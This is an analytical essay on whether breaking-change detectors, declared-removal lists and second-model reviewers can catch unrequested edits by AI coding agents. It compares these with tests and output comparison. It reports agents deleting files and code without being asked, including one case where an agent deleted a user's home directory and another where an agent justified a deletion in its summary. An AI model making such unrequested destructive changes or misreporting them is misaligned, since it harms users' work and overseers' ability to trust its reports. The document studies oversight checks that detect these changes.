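If a refactoring moves the function `void` out of payments.py but keeps `payments.void` as a second name for it, every program that calls `payments.void` still works. AexPy tracks such names, so it has the information needed to avoid reporting a removal. A detector that checks only the patch for payments.py could report one, because the definition of `void` is gone from that file. Refactorings often move code, so this error would raise the rate of reported breaking changes for refactoring in particular.

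The researchers say false alarms can also come from functions defined inside other functions, which aren't public but can look public in a fragment of code. They also counted changes to functions that no other program uses, on the grounds that research on interfaces normally does so.

The two reviewers confirmed that the changes matched the patterns, not that they were mistakes. The study doesn't compare the pull requests with what the agents were asked to do, so it counts requested removals along with accidental ones. It also counts a new required parameter the same as a missing function and gives no separate figures for removals, so the 3.45% can't be used to work out how often agents deleted anything.

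## Whether breaking-change detection can serve as a general check

A harness could run a breaking-change detector after every edit and hold back any edit that removed or changed a public function or class. The evidence suggests that this would not work well as a general check, because many unrequested changes don't affect the public interface and many changes to the interface are requested.

### The case for it

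The check is fast. Roseau took 117 milliseconds on average to process a commit to Google's Guava library when Latappy and colleagues had it reparse only the changed files. The check also needs no second model, and its result doesn't depend on whether the agent believes a function is deprecated.

Breaking-change detection also covers code that tests miss. *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (Monce, Degueule and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on 262 Java projects. The projects' own tests caught 47% of the faults that researchers had planted in direct dependencies and 35% of those in indirect dependencies.

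An agent may lack tests even for code it wrote only a few requests earlier. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) follows agents through chains of requests on the same project. For every model, the most common first failure was a regression, meaning that the agent broke something that had worked before. In 1,111 of the 1,251 cases where a protected test failed, the test belonged to an earlier request in the same chain. The agent had never seen that test and no longer had the conversation in which it wrote the code. An interface comparison requires neither the test nor the conversation, because the old functions are still in the old file, but it can help only with regressions that change an interface.

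### Which losses it would catch

How the agent lost the content makes no difference to the detector. It can even catch a deletion by shell command if the harness runs the check after commands as well as edits. Whether it catches a deletion depends much more on what kind of content is missing.

| Missing content | Would the detector report it? |
|---|---|
| A public function, such as `void` | Yes |
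| A private helper, such as `_check_limit` | No |
| The audit line inside `refund` | No |
| A comment or docstring | No |
| A setting in a configuration file | Only in formats with their own detector, such as OpenAPI |
| A paragraph in a report | No |
| A whole Python file | Yes, if it contained public names |
| Any other whole file | Usually not |

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents make several of these changes without being asked. The agents had narrow tasks in real projects, such as writing one function, moving a function to another file or deleting a file. The table shows the highest rate for any combination of agent and model, and the highest rate for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

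| Unrequested change | Highest rate | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Signature of the target function | 4.5% | 0% |
| Docstring, when writing a function | 59.3% | 2.2% |
| Body or docstring, in file-management tasks | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Other code or imports that should have stayed | 21.5% | 8.5% |
| Deleted files, in file-management tasks | 24.0% | 12.0% |

Signature changes, which a detector is best at finding, were the rarest. The fourth row could include some lost public functions, so the detector may cover more than the first row suggests. The deletion rates don't apply to ordinary edits, because many of these tasks asked the agent to delete or move something. When agents only had to write a function, they deleted other files in at most 0.5% of cases.

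### Changed behaviour behind the same interface

Breaking changes made by people show a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues cite a study of 1,519 breaking changes in JavaScript packages, of which 68.1% changed behaviour and only 13.9% removed something from the interface. According to *Who Broke Me?* (2026), the maintainers had marked these changes as breaking, so the figures are weak evidence about accidental ones.

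In a study of 296 behavioural incompatibilities in Java, 54.7% changed a return value, 35.5% changed which errors a function raised, and 9.8%, like the loss of the audit line, changed stored data or other side effects.

Some changes in behaviour are visible in the interface. When the Python library Scikit-Learn changed the default value of one parameter, the accuracy of a model in one example rose from 0.05 to 0.82 without any error message. Griffe would warn about the new default, but not about its effect on accuracy.

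Such cases seem to be uncommon. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles*, collected 77 Python pull requests that had caused regressions and 77 that apparently had not. They searched all 154 for five warning signs, including removed parameters, changed defaults and changed exception types. Only 13 had any. Even if all 13 had caused regressions, these signs would have caught only 17% of the 77 that did. The five signs don't include removed functions, so a full detector could do better.

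A static tool can also compare the bodies of functions. Uppdatera, a tool for Java, looks for changes in the functions that a project can reach. Chen and colleagues report that it found 74% of faults in direct dependencies and 64% in indirect ones, while tests found 47% and 35%. But if a user asked an agent to add a timeout to `refund`, such a tool would probably flag `refund` itself, because its body has to change. Wider coverage therefore makes it more important to know what the user asked for.

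### Telling requested changes from unrequested ones

A detector also warns about deletions that the user asked for, and most changes in behaviour are intentional, at least when people write the code. In *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, Pradel (2025) examined 164 output differences caused by pull requests to popular Python projects and judged 139 (85%) to be intended. In *DiffTestGen* (2026), a model classified only seven of 70 pull requests with changed behaviour as regressions, and manual inspection confirmed five.

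One way to supply the missing information is to declare, before the edit, which names the task may remove. With A and A′ again as the public names in the old and new versions, and D as the declared removals, the harness should stop the edit whenever this set isn't empty:

U = (A − A′) − D

For the timeout request, D is empty. If the new file has only `charge` and `refund`, U contains `void` and the edit fails the check. If the user had asked to delete `void`, D would contain it and the edit would pass.

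The harness could apply the same rule to functions whose bodies changed. The timeout request should change only `refund`, so the harness would warn about a missing audit line in `charge`, but it still would not warn about one in `refund`, where the task allows changes.

Who writes the list also matters. An agent that has already decided `void` is dead code can add it to the list, but a person can check one or two names more easily than a long diff.

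In *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested declarations for whole files on 40 tasks in one company's software. Before each task, a separate agent listed which files the coding agent could edit, which it had to edit and which it should leave alone. With these lists, edits outside the expected files fell from 56 to 22, and fully acceptable patches rose from 9 to 18. The lists also helped the agent find the right files, which may explain part of the gain. Some patches failed because the list was too narrow. The researchers ran each task only once with the lists and once without, so chance could also have affected the results.

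Those lists were only advice, which may not be enough. When Do and colleagues added rules about staying within the task to the prompts of two agents, the average rate of misbehaviour barely changed, from 12.8% to 13.0% for one and from 18.2% to 17.0% for the other. Giving the agents a few special-purpose tools and rules chosen for each task reduced the rates to 6.1% and 12.3%, but one agent could still change files through its ordinary editor or the shell. A harness therefore has to compare the files themselves with the declaration.

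A second model could instead read each warning and decide whether the request explains it. Pradel's tool, Testora, does this for differences in output. When GPT-4o-mini answered a single question about intent, it caught 91% of the unintended differences, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. When it answered five narrower questions, it caught only 60% of them, but 58% of its warnings were correct.

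Deciding whether "add a timeout parameter to refund" requires deleting `void` should be easier than interpreting a changed number, and newer models should also do better. The second model should see the user's original request as well as the agent's summary, because the agent may justify the deletion in its summary, as in the Makefile case.

Stating the intent of a change early may help more than adding it at the end. ORION, a tool built by Fu, Qi and colleagues, lists which behaviour should stay and which should change before it generates tests. When the researchers had it generate tests directly from the diff, the share of regressions it found fell from 64% to 26%. Leaving the intent out of only the final judgement lowered the share to 61%, which could be due to chance. Generating tests directly from the diff also removed other analysis, so the larger drop can't be attributed entirely to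 the missing lists.

### How much a person would have to review

Ferdous and colleagues found potential breaking changes in 11.3% of agents' pull requests, or 113 out of every 1,000. They didn't record how many of these changes users had requested, so the table assumes either 85%, the share in Pradel's sample of people's pull requests, or 50%, in case agents make many more unrequested changes than people do.

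The lower rows assume that a model as accurate as Pradel's five-question version reads the warnings first. That version wrongly flagged about 8% of intended differences.

| Per 1,000 pull requests | 85% requested | 50% requested |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the detector | 113 | 113 |
| Flagged and unrequested | 17 | 57 |
| Left for a person after the model's review | 18 | 38 |
| Unrequested changes among those | 10 | 34 |
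| Unrequested changes the model lets through | 7 | 23 |

A person would need about nine and a half hours to review all 113, assuming five minutes each. That is 33 minutes per unrequested change found under the first assumption and 10 minutes under the second. Using the model would cut the review time to about 1.5 or 3 hours, but it would miss about 40% of the unrequested changes that the detector had flagged.

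This amount of work is manageable, but the 17 or 57 include only unrequested changes that affect the interface. The person would never see a pull request whose only fault was a missing audit line. The flag rate also comes from finished pull requests. An agent that moves `void` to another file may delete it in one edit and add it to the new file in the next, so a check after every edit would raise alarms that a check at the end of the task would not.

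The harness could also send each warning back to the agent before involving a person, which worked well for two of the three models in Wynter's experiment.

### Comparison with tests, type checks and output comparison

Running a project's existing tests catches many of the regressions that agents cause. In *TensorBench* (2026), 16.1% of Claude 4.7's patches broke at least one existing test, down from 27.1% for Claude 4.6. For Codex, the share rose from 28.1% with version 5.3 to 36.7% with 5.4, then fell to 23.6% with 5.5, although each new version solved a larger share of tasks. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 41 of Qwen Code's 396 repairs caused regressions, and the worst repairs in the study each broke hundreds of tests.

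An agent can also use tests while it works. *TDAD* (2026) describes a tool that shows the agent which tests a change could affect. In one experiment, the agent became more cautious, returning no patch in 26% of tasks instead of 14%, while the share of tasks solved fell only from 31% to 29%. None of the patches in that experiment both solved its task and broke an existing test, so rejecting patches that broke tests would not have reduced the number of tasks solved.

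A type checker or compiler reports a missing function only where the project's remaining code still refers to it. If only other companies' programs call `void`, the check passes, but an interface comparison would still report that the function is missing.

Output comparison can find changes that leave the interface alone. Monce and colleagues planted 158 changes to test GILESI. Each change replaced the whole body of a library function with a fixed return value but kept its signature, so an interface comparison would have missed all of them, whereas GILESI missed only seven.

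A tool of this kind could even catch the lost audit line if it recorded the calls that payments.py makes to `audit`, because the old version of `refund` makes one such call and the new version makes none. This would work only if a test runs `refund`.

| Check | Measured cost | Finds a missing `void` | Finds a missing audit line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface comparison | About 0.1 seconds per commit in Guava | Yes | No |
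| Type checking | Varies by project | If remaining code refers to it | No |
| Existing tests | Varies by project | If a test calls it | If a test checks the log |
| Output comparison | 12 to 15 minutes per pull request | If a test input calls it | If the comparison includes the log |

The times for output comparison come from Testora and ORION, which also have to generate the test inputs. At Testora's average of 12.3 minutes, 1,000 pull requests would take about 205 hours of computing time, although using the model would cost only about $3. At Roseau's speed, the same number of interface comparisons would take two minutes.

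Output comparison is therefore better suited to finished pull requests than to every edit. It also misses many regressions. ORION found 64% of those in its benchmark, and 59% of its warnings were correct. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5, asked to judge the same pull requests, found 42% of the regressions, and 71% of its warnings were correct.

### Headings, entries and files

Interface comparison works because a file has few public names and a program can easily list them. Many documents also have parts that a program could list.

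| Document | What to compare | What could still go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Date, payee and amount of each entry | A note attached to an entry |
| Configuration file | Full path of every setting | Part of a setting's value |
| Report | Headings, tables, footnotes and citations | A sentence |
| Spreadsheet | Sheets and cells that contain formulas | Part of a formula |
| Makefile | Names of the shortcuts | A command within a shortcut |

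These lists would have caught some of the losses users reported, including the shortcuts missing from the Makefile and the sections missing from the LaTeX document. Detectors for web interfaces already compare OpenAPI files this way. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which 1,211 of 3,075 web interfaces had removed an address without first marking it as deprecated.

Comparing entries is safer than counting them, as Laban and colleagues did in DELEGATE-52, because it also finds entries that the model has replaced with invented ones. If some entries are identical, the program also has to compare the number of copies.

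The check is most useful when the task should preserve every item. For example, when an agent splits a ledger by category, an ordinary diff marks every entry as changed. But the new files together should contain exactly the same entries as the old one, with amounts that add up to the same total, and a program can check both without knowing anything else about the request. If the user asks for a shorter report, some headings probably should disappear, so the harness again needs a declaration or a reviewer.

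For whole files, the simplest list is the names of all files in a folder. Do and colleagues found unrequested deletions by comparing such lists from before and after each run. The comparison works for any type of file and catches deletions by shell command, but only in the folders listed. For example, a list of the project's files would not have shown that Codex had deleted a user's home directory.

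None of these lists would catch a loss inside an item, such as the condition about compliant invoices that an agent dropped in Wu and Wu's test.
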